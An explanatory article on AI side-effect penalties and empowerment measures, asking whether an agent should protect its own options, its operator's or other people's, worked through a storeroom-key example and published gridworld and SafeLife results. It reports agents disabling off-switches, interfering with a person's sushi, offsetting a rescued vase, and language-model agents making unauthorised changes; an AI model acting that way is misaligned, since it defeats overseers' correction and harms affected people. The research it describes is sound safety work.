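# Whose options are preserved when an AI agent is told to keep options open

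## What it means to keep options open, and for whom

In AI safety research, an agent is a program or robot that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal people have given it. An option is an outcome that some party could still bring about from the present situation, and keeping options open means acting so that many outcomes remain within reach. In several methods for making AI agents cautious, designers measure options, then reward the agent for preserving them or penalise it for destroying them. But options always belong to someone, and the same action can leave the agent able to do everything it could do before while leaving a person able to do much less. Researchers disagree about whose options an agent should protect.

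A small example shows the difference. A storeroom has ten cells, squares of floor that a robot and a person can share. Six are in a front room, and four are in a back room behind a locked door with only one key. A robot, the agent, has just finished a job with the key and is standing beside its hook in the front room, where there is also a person. The agent can hang up the key or keep it. Either way, the agent can reach all ten cells, because it can use the key it holds or take it back off the hook. The person can reach all ten if the key is on the hook, but only six if the agent keeps it.

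### Why designers want options kept open

The goals people give agents are usually incomplete. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, describes a user who types "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files, which the instruction didn't rule out. An agent that asked about every detail would be useless, and in *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in missing details on their own while carefully controlling their side effects. It also wants them to take extra care with actions that are hard or impossible to reverse, such as deleting a file or sending an email.

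A flat ban on irreversible actions would go too far, because some tasks require them. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, contrast a robot that breaks a vase because it stands on the shortest path with a robot that breaks eggs to make an omelette it was asked for. Neither robot can undo what it did, but the first could have done its job without breaking the vase by taking a slightly longer path.

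Reversibility matters because people correct their mistakes as they go. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes the design of an agent as a repeated exchange in which the designers state a goal, the agent pursues it, and the designers notice what they got wrong and state a better one. This works only if the better goal is still achievable by then. A factory robot that went to the wrong place can turn round, but if it has smashed an expensive machine, fixing its instructions won't repair the machine. The designers can't tell the robot in advance which outcomes to keep achievable, because they don't yet know where their instructions are wrong. So they ask it to keep many outcomes achievable, in the hope that the right one is among them.

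People's wishes also change, even when they stated them correctly the first time. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects evidence from psychology and economics that preferences shift with age, circumstances and the act of choosing, and that AI systems contribute to these shifts. An agent that arranges the world to suit a person's current instruction may leave few ways to carry out a different one later.

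### States, actions, policies and values

The usual measures of options come from the mathematics of decision processes. A state is a full description of the world at one moment. In the storeroom, it includes the positions of the agent, the person and the key, and whether the door is open. An action is something a party can do in one time step, such as moving to a neighbouring cell, waiting, or taking the key. For each state and action, a transition rule gives the probability of every possible next state. The world is deterministic when each action has exactly one possible result. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

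A reward function represents a goal by assigning a number to each state, or to each state and action together. Later rewards usually count for less, so a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 five steps away is worth 0.59 today. The value function gives the discounted total reward a party can expect from each state if it follows a certain policy. The optimal value is the total under the best policy available to it. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) interpret the optimal value as the agent's ability to achieve the goal that the reward function describes, and they base their definition of power on its average over many reward functions.

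A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, transitions and rewards for a single decision-maker. With several decision-makers it becomes a Markov game, in which the next state depends on what everybody does. What the person can reach then depends on what the agent will do later. If the agent keeps the key but unlocks the door whenever the person walks up to it, the person can still reach all ten cells. Measuring one party's options therefore requires an assumption about how the others will behave. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) includes this assumption in its notation by defining a human's empowerment relative to the robot's policy. The storeroom example assumes that the agent decides what to do with the key and then stands still.

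### Three measures, each with an owner

Reachability measures how surely and how soon a party can get from one state to another. Krakovna and colleagues define it for the agent. With an index i for the party whose actions count, the reachability of state y from state x is

Rᵢ(x; y) = max over πᵢ of E[γᴺ]

Here πᵢ is a policy for party i, N is the number of steps that policy needs to get from x to y, and E[…] is the expected value, or the average over chance outcomes. The target itself scores 1. With γ = 0.9, a state the party is sure to reach in one step scores 0.9, one it is sure to reach in two steps scores 0.81, and one it can never reach scores 0. With γ = 1, timing doesn't matter, and the formula gives the party's highest achievable probability of ever reaching y. With γ = 0.9, a cell in the back room that is five steps from the person, counting the stop at the hook, has a reachability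 for the person of 0.59 when the key is on the hook and 0 when the agent keeps it.

Attainable utility swaps the target state for a goal of any kind. It is the best expected score a party could get on a reward function r if it began pursuing r now:

Vᵢ(x; r) = max over πᵢ of E[r(s₀) + γ r(s₁) + γ² r(s₂) + …]

where s₀ is the present state x and s₁, s₂ and so on are the states that follow. This is the optimal value again, with an owner attached. Let r pay 1 for every step the person spends in that same back-room cell. The person's attainable utility is then 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ + …, which comes to 5.9, with the key on the hook, and 0 without it. For a goal that concerns only the front room the key makes no difference, so the answer depends on which reward functions the designer decides to check. Krakovna and colleagues point out that reachability is roughly a special case: give every state its own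 reward function, worth 1 on arrival and 0 otherwise, and let each arrival count only once.

Empowerment does without goals. It dates from 2005, when Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment*, were looking for a general account of why an organism should prefer some situations to others. A bacterium surrounded by sugar, a high-ranking chimpanzee and a person with money in the bank can all do more next than their less fortunate fellows, and a player of the board game Othello does better on average with more legal moves. Simply counting actions won't work, because many different actions have the same result. So they treated the link between an agent's actions and its later perceptions as a communication channel, and took empowerment to be the most information the agent could send through it:

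Empᵢ(x) = max over p(aᵢ) of I(Aᵢ; Sᵢ)

Aᵢ is a sequence of n actions by party i, starting from state x. Sᵢ is what the party perceives after the last action, and p(aᵢ) is a probability distribution over the possible sequences. I(Aᵢ; Sᵢ) is their mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the perception. Empowerment is zero if the party perceives the same thing whatever it does. Each additional bit of empowerment doubles the number of distinct outcomes the party can reliably choose between. In a companion paper from the same year, *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open."

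The "your" in that advice meant the animal or robot doing the choosing. Klyubin and colleagues defined what an agent does solely through its own perceptions, so the calculation ignored what anyone else perceived. But i can also stand for a person while a machine does the calculating, and later researchers have used the formula that way. Some of them also change the quantity. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) leave out the maximum and measure effective empowerment, their term for the information carried by the actions a party actually tends to take. By that measure, someone who never goes into the back room loses nothing when the key disappears, though they do lose something under the original measure, because it covers everything they could have done.

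### The storeroom in numbers

In a deterministic world empowerment comes down to counting. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a later introduction to the subject, derive this in a few lines. Mutual information is a difference between two uncertainties, I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the actions are known. If every sequence of actions has one sure result, it is zero. That leaves H(S), which is largest when all the reachable outcomes are equally likely, and for k equally likely outcomes it equals log₂ k. The person in the storeroom therefore has

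log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits if the agent hangs up the key, and

log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits if the agent keeps it.

The agent's own empowerment is 3.32 bits in both cases.

These figures assume that moves are deterministic. If the lock sometimes jammed, H(S | A) would no longer be zero, and the person with access to the key would have somewhat less than 3.32 bits. The figures also assume that the horizon n is long enough for the person to fetch the key and walk to the farthest cell, and that the person can wait, so that a short trip can also end on the last step. In a 100-cell maze that Klyubin and colleagues tested, a horizon of ten moves gave 6.41 bits even from the best-placed cell, which corresponds to about 85 cells. With a very short horizon, the key would make no difference, because the person couldn't get through the door in time.

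The count also covers only the cell where the person ends up. In another experiment by Klyubin and colleagues, an agent on an open grid had 5.93 bits of empowerment over five moves. When it could push a box and perceive where the box was, the figure rose to as much as 7.79 bits near the box, because the agent could now end in the same cell with the box in different places. Counting where the key ends up would similarly raise the person's figure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories, so they treat two routes to the same cell as different outcomes if an observer can tell them apart.

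How large the loss looks depends on the measure. With γ = 1, the person's reachability averaged over the ten cells falls from 1 to 0.6. Empowerment falls by 0.74 bits, or 22%. Attainable utility can be calculated with the random goals that Turner, Smith and colleagues use in an example: each cell has a random value between 0 and 1, and the person, assumed to be very patient, goes to the best cell they can reach and stays there. The expected best of k such draws is k/(k + 1), so the person's average score per step falls from 10/11 to 6/7, a drop of under 6%.

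| Measure | Agent, either choice | Person, key on hook | Person, agent keeps key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average reachability of the ten cells (γ = 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Average attainable utility per step, random goals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Empowerment | 3.32 bits | 3.32 bits | 2.58 bits |

The logarithm also makes the size of a loss depend on how much the person had to begin with. Someone with a hundred cells who lost four would lose 0.06 bits. Going from two cells to one would be a loss of one bit, which is more than the person in the storeroom loses when the entire back room is lost.

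### Four parties

So far the person has had no particular relation to the agent. They might be the operator, who directs the agent now and told it to tidy the shelves. They might be a third party, who is affected by the agent but doesn't direct it, such as a colleague who keeps tools in the back room. Or they might be a later overseer, who will correct, redirect or stop the agent, such as next week's supervisor, who has an off-switch for the agent on the back wall. The numbers are the same in every case. One person can hold several of these roles, and the agent is also a party.

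AI developers draw similar lines. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), Anthropic's description of the values it wants its Claude models to have, separates the "principals" whose instructions Claude should follow from third parties whose interests it should only take into account. The principals are Anthropic, the businesses that build on its platform and the people who use what they build. The document treats humans' ability to oversee and correct the model separately, and gives it higher priority than helpfulness.

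Some methods use the agent's own options as a stand-in for everyone's. Krakovna and colleagues, and Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, base their penalties on what the agent can still reach or achieve. Such penalties can also protect other people's options, since nobody else can have a vase whole once the agent has smashed it. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, note that these measures work "from the agent's perspective rather than measuring human capability".

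The options could also be the operator's. Yang and colleagues describe assistants that try to raise the effective empowerment of the one person they serve, without having to guess that person's goals. In the storeroom, such an assistant would look at the person's column of the table if the person were its operator, but would otherwise have no reason to.

Heitzig and Potham want everybody's options to count. They calculate each person's power from how well that person could attain each of many possible goals, then combine the results in a way that favours the people with the least power. On their scale, a person who is sure to attain whichever of k goals they choose has log₂ k bits of power, so with one goal per cell, the storeroom example again gives 3.32 and 2.58 bits.

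The remaining answer gives priority to later overseers' options. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli touch on it when they write that the agent staying able to pursue the right goal isn't enough, since "we also must remain able to implement the correction". Which cells a person loses matters a great deal here. A supervisor who can reach nine cells out of ten still has 3.17 bits of empowerment, even if the off-switch is in the tenth.

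## The case for measuring the agent's own options

Between 2018 and 2020, researchers at DeepMind, Oregon State University and UC Berkeley published three methods for keeping agents from causing side effects. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, defines a side effect as a disruption of the agent's surroundings that its objective didn't require. All three methods measure what the agent itself can still do. This looks like the wrong quantity, because if a robot breaks a vase, the owner bears the loss. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, raised this objection with Alexander Turner, who had led the work on one of the methods. Turner replied that the agent's abilities are easier to measure, and that under the right conditions they limit how much a person can lose.

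An agent has a fixed list of actions and can learn what they do by trying them, which is enough to estimate its attainable utility for any goal a designer writes down. To do the same for a person, the designer would first have to specify the person's possible actions, and Turner told Filan that he didn't know how to deal with the problems this raises. In *Towards a New Impact Measure*, the post in which he proposed his method, he had considered defining impact by what humanity can attain, but set that aside as complicated. He reported that using the agent's attainable utilities as a proxy also produced better behaviour. The agent also doesn't have to work out what anyone wants, so a wrong guess about someone's preferences can't make the calculation wrong.

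### What an obedient agent can do for its operator

The argument linking the agent's abilities to the operator's assumes that the operator can give the agent a new goal at any time, and that the agent will then drop the old goal and pursue the new one. If the agent is still able to achieve the new goal, the operator can have it achieved, even if they couldn't do it with their own hands. Turner described this as a lower bound on how far the value of the person's true goal can fall. Suppose the goal r has no negative rewards, and the agent waits while the operator takes d steps to notice a problem and give the order. If nothing else changes in the meantime, the bound is

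V_operator(x; r) ≥ γᵈ · V_agent(x; r)

With γ = 0.9 and a delay of two steps, the operator keeps at least 81% of whatever the agent could have attained.

The person in the storeroom lost four cells only because the agent kept the key and then stood still. If the person is the operator and the agent obeys, they can regain all ten cells by telling it to unlock the back room. Even an obedient agent couldn't help if it had dropped the key down a drain. Counting the agent's own cells separates the two cases correctly, because the agent can reach ten cells with the key and six without it.

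This argument depends on the agent obeying people. Turner agreed with Filan that his method assumes some corrigibility, meaning that the agent is ready to accept correction. An agent that nobody can correct might go on doing "some modest version of the imperfect thing indefinitely". The agent's score must also reflect something the person values. Turner's example of a mismatch is a robot that can drink more coffee per minute than its owner. The bound covers only people who can give the agent orders, so other people can lose options while the agent keeps all of its own.

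### Three ways of scoring the agent's options

Krakovna and colleagues build their penalty from two parts that a designer can choose separately. At every step the agent receives

r − β · d(x; x′)

where r is the reward for its task, x is the state it has reached, and x′ is a baseline, the state used for comparison. The deviation measure d says how much worse or how different x is, and the weight β sets the exchange rate between the task and the penalty. With a suitable β, the penalty is enough to send the robot round the vase, but not enough to stop it making the omelette.

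The simplest deviation measure is 1 − R(x; x′), the difficulty of getting back to the baseline. It stops working as soon as the task calls for anything irreversible. Once the baseline is out of reach, the penalty is already at its maximum of 1, and the agent can break a hundred vases for the price of one. Relative reachability avoids this by looking at every state:

d(x; x′) = average over all states y of max(R(x′; y) − R(x; y), 0)

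For each state y, the formula measures how much less reachable y is for the agent from the present state than from the baseline. Gains count as zero, so the method penalises only losses. If the agent in the storeroom loses the key, and the list of states covers only the ten cells, then with γ = 1 the reachability of four cells falls from 1 to 0 and the penalty is 4/10, or 0.4.

Attainable utility preservation, the method of Turner and colleagues, uses a set of auxiliary goals r₁, r₂ and so on, which serve only to measure the agent's abilities. Let Q(x, a; rₖ) be the best expected score on goal rₖ if the agent takes action a now and pursues rₖ from then on, and let ∅ stand for doing nothing. Then

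penalty(x, a) = Σₖ |Q(x, a; rₖ) − Q(x, ∅; rₖ)|

scale(x) = Σₖ Q(x, ∅; rₖ)

and the agent's reward is r(x, a) − λ · penalty(x, a) / scale(x). The scale removes the effect of the units in which the auxiliary rewards happen to come, and λ plays the part of β.

Suppose the agent could score 5, 3 and 2 on three auxiliary goals after doing nothing, and 5, 4 and 0 after some action. The penalty is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3 and the scale is 5 + 3 + 2 = 10. With λ = 0.67, the value in the main experiments, the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.20. If only decreases in score counted, the reduction would be 0.13.

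Attainable utility preservation thus penalises any change, including improvements. Turner and colleagues included improvements to discourage the agent from avoiding shutdown, even though no designer minds if the agent becomes better at what they want. Suppose people will switch the agent off if it does nothing. An agent that is off can't score on anything, so avoiding shutdown raises nearly all of its auxiliary values, and a penalty on losses alone would miss this. Turner's original post applies the same reasoning to an agent that gathers resources or improves its own algorithms, since both make a wide range of goals easier. Krakovna and colleagues point out that the penalty also makes it harder for the agent to bring about changes people would welcome.

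Since the designers don't yet know the right goal, Turner and colleagues drew the auxiliary goals at random, giving each state a reward between 0 and 1. They reasoned that abilities tend to rise and fall together. Spilt paint interferes with every objective that needs a clean factory floor, and a broken machine interferes with making any of its products. If abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random goals before one resembled "don't cause side effects". In the tests, five were enough. Turner told Filan that he had no formal explanation for this in 2019 and wrote *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to look for one.

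Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the thought that damage matters because people may want the agent to do something else in the same place afterwards. Their agent receives a bonus instead of a penalty:

bonus(x) = β · D(x) · average over goal states g of E[γ^N(x; g)]

N(x; g) is the fewest steps the agent needs to reach g from x. D(x) is 1 if the current task has just ended and 1 − γ otherwise, as though the task had a 1 − γ chance of ending at each step. The bonus therefore represents the expected score on an unknown second task that begins wherever the first one stopped. If the only possible second task is to return to the starting state, the formula simply rewards reversibility.

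### Baselines and the person at the sushi bar

In that basic form, the future-task reward has no baseline, so anything that reduces the agent's ability to complete future tasks reduces the bonus, even if the agent didn't cause it. Relative reachability and attainable utility have the same problem if the baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when the agent began.

Krakovna and colleagues show the result in a small gridworld modelled on a sushi restaurant. After each of the agent's actions, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi one square to the right, towards a hungry person who will eat it when it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and it can get there in the same number of steps whether or not it touches the dish. Once the person has eaten the sushi, the agent can never again reach any state that contains it. This counts as a loss compared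 with the starting state, so the agent takes the dish off the belt.

On a scale where 1 is the behaviour the designers wanted and 0 is interference, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8. The penalties made the agent behave worse because they led it to protect its own access to the food by interfering with the person who was about to eat it.

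The 2020 paper gives a formal test for this. With the task reward set to zero, the agent has an incentive to interfere if some policy earns more bonus than a chosen default, such as doing nothing. In a world that will change irreversibly from state A to state B unless the agent intervenes, the agent can keep both states reachable by holding the world in A. Krakovna and colleagues calculate that this earns more bonus than doing nothing whenever the probability that the future task is A exceeds 1 − γ times the probability that it is B. With γ = 0.99, the agent will interfere unless B is at least a hundred times as likely as A.

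Their remedy is to compare the agent with a reference agent that has followed the default policy since the beginning and is now in state x′. The agent earns the reward for a future task only when both have reached the goal, so γ^N(x; g) becomes

γ^max(N(x; g), N(x′; g))

Suppose the reference agent needs five steps to reach some goal and γ = 0.9. An agent that needs five steps or fewer gets 0.59, while one that needs seven gets 0.48, so the bonus changes only if the agent is slower than the reference agent. When the person eats the sushi by default, the reference agent can't reach it, so the agent gains nothing by taking it. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic world no policy earns more of this bonus than the default policy does, and that the bonus creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They left the extension to worlds with chance events for later work.

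The reference agent uses the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This baseline fixes the sushi problem but can create another. In a second conveyor-belt world, a vase will break when it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. Rescuing the vase makes states with a broken vase harder to reach than they are in the baseline, and discounted relative reachability penalizes the agent for this at every step. In the tests, the agent collected its points and then put the vase back on the belt. Researchers call this offsetting. Filan's example is an agent that cures cancer and then kills as many people as cancer would have killed.

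The stepwise inaction baseline removes the incentive to offset by comparing the agent's latest action with doing nothing for that one step, so each action incurs its penalty only once, when the agent takes it. But one step is too short to reveal slow damage. If the agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline also includes a broken vase. Both groups therefore add inaction rollouts. They simulate the agent doing nothing for a while, once after the action and once without it, and compare the two futures.

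Rollouts don't cover every case. In an example from the 2020 paper, an agent has to open the front door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. Opening the door incurs a penalty for the predicted breakage. But once the door is open, the vase breaks by default, so the agent has no reason to close the door. When Filan raised this case, Turner said the stepwise baseline was meant to let people respond to what the agent had done, and that it doesn't distinguish a person's response from a gust of wind. He knew of no clean way to separate the two, and added that in his own version closing the door would incur a second penalty.

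Krakovna and colleagues concluded in 2020 that designers should run the baseline from the beginning after all. That makes offsetting possible again, and none of their test worlds that year checked for it. In their 2023 review of the field, *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel argue that some offsetting is welcome, since a robot that opens a door on its way to buy groceries should shut it. Undoing an old change is more dangerous, because people may have made decisions that rely on that change.

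Both inaction baselines also require a sensible definition of doing nothing. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, and compared with a crash, spilling coffee on the seats removes no options.

### The gridworld tests

Researchers first tested these methods in worlds with a few dozen states. In a test by Krakovna and colleagues, a box blocked the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushed the box permanently into a corner. On a slightly longer route, it pushed the box to the side, where it could still move it. The agent couldn't restore the exact starting position after either route, so the simple unreachability penalty was at its maximum for both, and the agent took the short one. Relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1 with every baseline.

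For each penalty in each world, the experimenters chose the β that gave the best average performance. They measured performance by what the designers really wanted, which the agent couldn't see. The results therefore show that a good setting exists in these worlds, but not how a designer would find it without already knowing which behaviour counts as damage.

Turner and colleagues tested agents in five grid worlds. In one, the agent can wedge a crate in a corner. In another, a person paces across the agent's path, and contact removes the person from the grid. In a third, an off-switch ends the episode within two steps unless the agent disables it. The other two are the vase rescue and a world where the agent can block a pallet on its way to a person. The standard setting used 30 random auxiliary goals, and most of the agents had a perfect model of the world and could plan nine steps ahead.

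| Agent | Crate | Pacing person | Off-switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction baseline, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Attainable utility (stepwise baseline, any change) | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same, inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
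| Same, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same, without planning ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

The pacing person test is the best evidence in the table for using the agent's abilities as a proxy. Nobody told the agent that people matter, and its auxiliary goals were random. It still walked around the person, because removing them would have changed what it could attain. The pallet test shows how much the agent's behavior depends on the baseline. When the baseline was the starting state, the same agent stopped the pallet from reaching the person.

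In the off-switch column, the agents that counted only losses disabled the switch, as the shutdown argument predicts. Krakovna and colleagues found the same with the inaction baseline. With both relative reachability and attainable utility, the agent disabled the switch when the penalty counted only losses and left it alone when the penalty counted any change. The agent that couldn't plan ahead failed for a different reason. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, and γ = 0.996, disabling the switch is worth 250, and waiting one step before disabling it is worth 249. The penalty is only 1 because the agent compares disabling the switch now with disabling it one step later. Comparing it with actual shutdown would have made the penalty 250.

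Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and a penalty on any change, so its two failures in the table don't count against reachability itself.

The 2020 tests of the future-task reward included the sushi belt, a vase on the shortest path, the blocking box, and versions of the puzzle game Sokoban. In the Sokoban versions, the agent collects coins and can reach them faster by pushing boxes into places they can never leave. The agent interfered with the sushi in every episode when the reward had no baseline. Adding a baseline stopped the interference, and the agent caused no side effects in the vase, box and two-box Sokoban worlds. A reward for reversibility protected the vase but not the boxes.

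Those results came from exact calculation, which ran out of memory on a Sokoban level with three boxes. Estimating the values with a neural network made that level feasible but was less reliable. The agent using these estimates averaged 1.04 side effects per episode on that level, compared with 3 for an agent without the bonus, and 0.05 interferences per episode on the sushi belt.

### SafeLife

Computing relative reachability exactly requires a value for every pair of states, so a world with a million states requires a trillion values. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a much larger test bed, and said that both relative reachability and attainable utility preservation needed further research before anyone could apply them to large, changing worlds.

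In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) tested attainable utility preservation on four tasks in SafeLife, a grid world with billions of possible states. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell lives or dies according to how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent moves through the grid, creating and destroying cells, and can disturb a pattern just by coming near it. In three of the tasks it earned points for building grey patterns in marked areas, and in the fourth for removing red cells. The grid also contained green patterns, which did not affect the points. The side-effect score measured how much the green cells at the end of an episode differed from what they would have been without the agent.

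Random rewards for individual states would have taken far too long to learn at this scale, so the researchers used a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent had seen into one number, which served as the reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could score on this reward and, in most tasks, another 3.9 million training on the task itself with the penalty. The comparison agent used the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), without a penalty.

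| Task | Side effects, as a share of PPO's | Task reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Building, few green cells | 28% | higher |
| Removing red cells | about 75% | similar |
| Building, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Building, with new yellow cells appearing at random | 39% | 111% |

An agent that protected its ability to pursue one meaningless goal disturbed fewer green patterns in every task, and usually did its own job about as well. But the goal was not completely arbitrary. When Turner and colleagues replaced the learned number with a random combination of pixels, the method roughly halved side effects in the task with random yellow cells and helped only slightly elsewhere. The results of using four or eight auxiliary goals instead of one were also surprising, because in the gridworlds more goals had meant fewer side effects.

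The experiments also included a much simpler penalty for every cell that differed from the starting state. In two of the three tasks without random yellow cells, agents trained with this penalty caused fewer side effects than those trained with attainable utility preservation, but they earned less reward. Where yellow cells kept appearing, the agent usually earned nothing and wandered erratically. Comparing against the starting state works only when the agent is the main source of change.

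In SafeLife, green cells represent a person's preferences, and the agent is the only one on the grid with options to lose. The tests show that the agent's abilities can serve as a proxy for what designers want to preserve, but they don't cover whether those abilities can also serve as a proxy for what another party can do.

### After 2020

Turner became less hopeful about using the method on very capable AI. He told Filan that even if designers could reliably limit an agent's impact, competing firms would be under pressure to raise the limit, and some would raise it too far. He still thought the method could be useful for the more modest goal of stopping robots from breaking things.

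Later papers adapt parts of the method. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five objectives in strict order of priority: defer to the human, keep the off-switch working, tell the truth, keep impact low, and do the task. The fourth is a version of attainable utility preservation for an agent that can't see the whole state of the world. The first makes the obedience that Turner assumes an explicit objective. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) applies the penalty to agents built on language models and replaces the agent's value functions with scores from separate overseers, which may be smaller models.

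Tool-using agents have also made irreversible actions an everyday problem. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) traces the concern to relative reachability and describes software guards that block tool calls whose effects would be hard to reverse. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. In 15.2% of runs, the agent made a change the user hadn't authorised, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to reply to a customer. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. The benchmark defines a side effect as a change the user hadn't authorised, and doesn't measure the agent's options.

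## When the agent keeps its options and other people lose theirs

Penalizing an agent for losing options protects other people only if the agent loses options when they do. A smashed vase meets this condition, because neither the robot nor its owner can have the vase back. A key in the robot's hand doesn't meet it, because the robot can still use the key and the owner can't. The difference comes from how the agent's model of the world represents people.

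### People as part of the environment

Turner and colleagues describe humans as "other agents implicitly present in the environment". In their gridworld tests, and in those of Krakovna and colleagues, the simulated people follow a script. One paces back and forth, and another eats whatever sushi arrives. The agent learns what tends to happen next without needing information about what else the person could have done.

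Let P(s′ | s, a, h) be the probability that the world moves from state s to state s′ when the agent takes action a and the person takes action h. Let π(h | s) be the probability that the person takes h in state s. The agent's model folds the two together:

T(s′ | s, a) = Σₕ π(h | s) · P(s′ | s, a, h)

If the person never takes an action in state s, its π is 0 and its term drops out of the sum, so T is the same wherever that action would have led. The agent's reachabilities and attainable utilities depend only on T, the discount factor and the goals the designer has chosen, and the baseline depends only on T, the starting state and what the agent has done so far. So if two worlds have the same T and the same starting state, each of the agent's actions gets the same penalty in both, even if the person has many unused choices in one world and none in the other. The person's own reachability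 can still differ, because calculating it means letting h vary freely in P.

Suppose the person in the storeroom spends all day at a desk in the front room and never touches the key. In one version of the storeroom, they could take the key off the hook and open the back door, while in the other the lock is so stiff that only the agent can turn it. The agent's transition table is the same in both versions. If the agent keeps the key, the person loses four cells in the first version and nothing in the second, but the agent's penalty is the same. Raising the weight β doesn't help, because it multiplies both penalties equally.

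Choices that people rarely make do enter the model, but with little weight. Imagine a person standing one step from a fire exit. With γ = 0.99, the reachability of "the person is outside" is 0.99 for the person. The agent can only wait for it to happen. If the person has a probability ε of leaving at each step, the agent's reachability for the same state is

εγ / (1 − (1 − ε)γ)

This comes to 0.50 for a person who leaves once in a hundred steps on average, and 0.01 for one who leaves once in ten thousand. An agent that bricks up a rarely used exit therefore loses almost nothing by its own measure, even though people install fire exits for rare emergencies.

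The proof doesn't apply if the designer gives the agent P as well as T and measures the person's options directly. That requires the list of human actions that Turner didn't know how to write down.

### What it costs to return the key

The storeroom is an invented example small enough to work out both penalties by hand. The agent is standing beside the hook, holding the key. If it does nothing for a step, it still has the key, so keeping the key matches the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent's penalty for keeping it is therefore zero for any discount factor, weight or set of auxiliary goals, even though the person loses four cells.

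Hanging up the key can still be penalized, because the agent then needs one extra step to take the key back before it can go to the back room. Suppose the four cells in the back room are three, four, five and six steps away for an agent with the key in its hand, and the penalty covers only the ten cells, as before. With γ = 0.9, the reachability of the nearest back-room cell falls from 0.73 to 0.66, and the average loss over all ten cells is 0.025. If the person takes the key off the hook at once and keeps it, the agent can't get into the back room, and the average loss is 0.25.

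| Relative reachability penalty, stepwise baseline | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent keeps the key | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent hangs it up and nobody takes it | 0.025 | 0.004 | 0 |
| Agent hangs it up and the person keeps it | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The middle row shrinks to zero because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, undiscounted relative reachability penalises only irreversible changes. The agent is then indifferent between keeping the key and hanging it up. The bottom row grows, and the penalty is largest when the agent returns a key that the person is going to use. With γ = 1, this penalty is 0.40, which equals the average reachability the person loses if the agent keeps the key, but the formula counts only the agent's loss.

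Attainable utility preservation gives a similar result. Take a single auxiliary goal that pays 1 for every step the agent spends in a certain back-room cell, m steps away. Hanging up the key delays everything by one step, so the value of the goal falls by a factor of γ. Penalty divided by scale is then

(γᵐ⁺¹ − γᵐ⁺²) / γᵐ⁺¹ = 1 − γ

whatever the distance. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.67, the agent's reward falls by 0.067. With γ = 0.996, the value Turner and colleagues used, it falls by less than 0.003. If the person takes the key for good, the whole value of the goal disappears, the ratio is 1, and the reward falls by 0.67 with either discount factor. In the published gridworlds, reaching the goal was worth 1, so this would cancel two thirds of the reward for a finished task. Adding goals that concern only the front room would dilute the penalty without changing its direction.

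Designers can't simply choose γ to suit the storeroom, either. In the tests by Turner and colleagues, low values of γ made the agent reluctant to move, because each step changed what was nearby. In the crate world, the agent performed best when γ was about 0.996 and got worse as γ approached 1, because the auxiliary values took longer to learn.

Changing the baseline can reverse the result. Suppose the agent started beside the key, which was on its hook, and took it to do its job. Under the inaction baseline, in which the agent never acts, the key would still be on the hook. Compared with that baseline, holding the key makes the back-room goal more attainable by a factor of 1/γ, a gain of 11% for γ = 0.9. A penalty on any change applies at every step until the agent returns the key, so the agent has a reason to return it. If the penalty covers only losses, the agent has no such reason, because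 holding the key only adds to what it can do.

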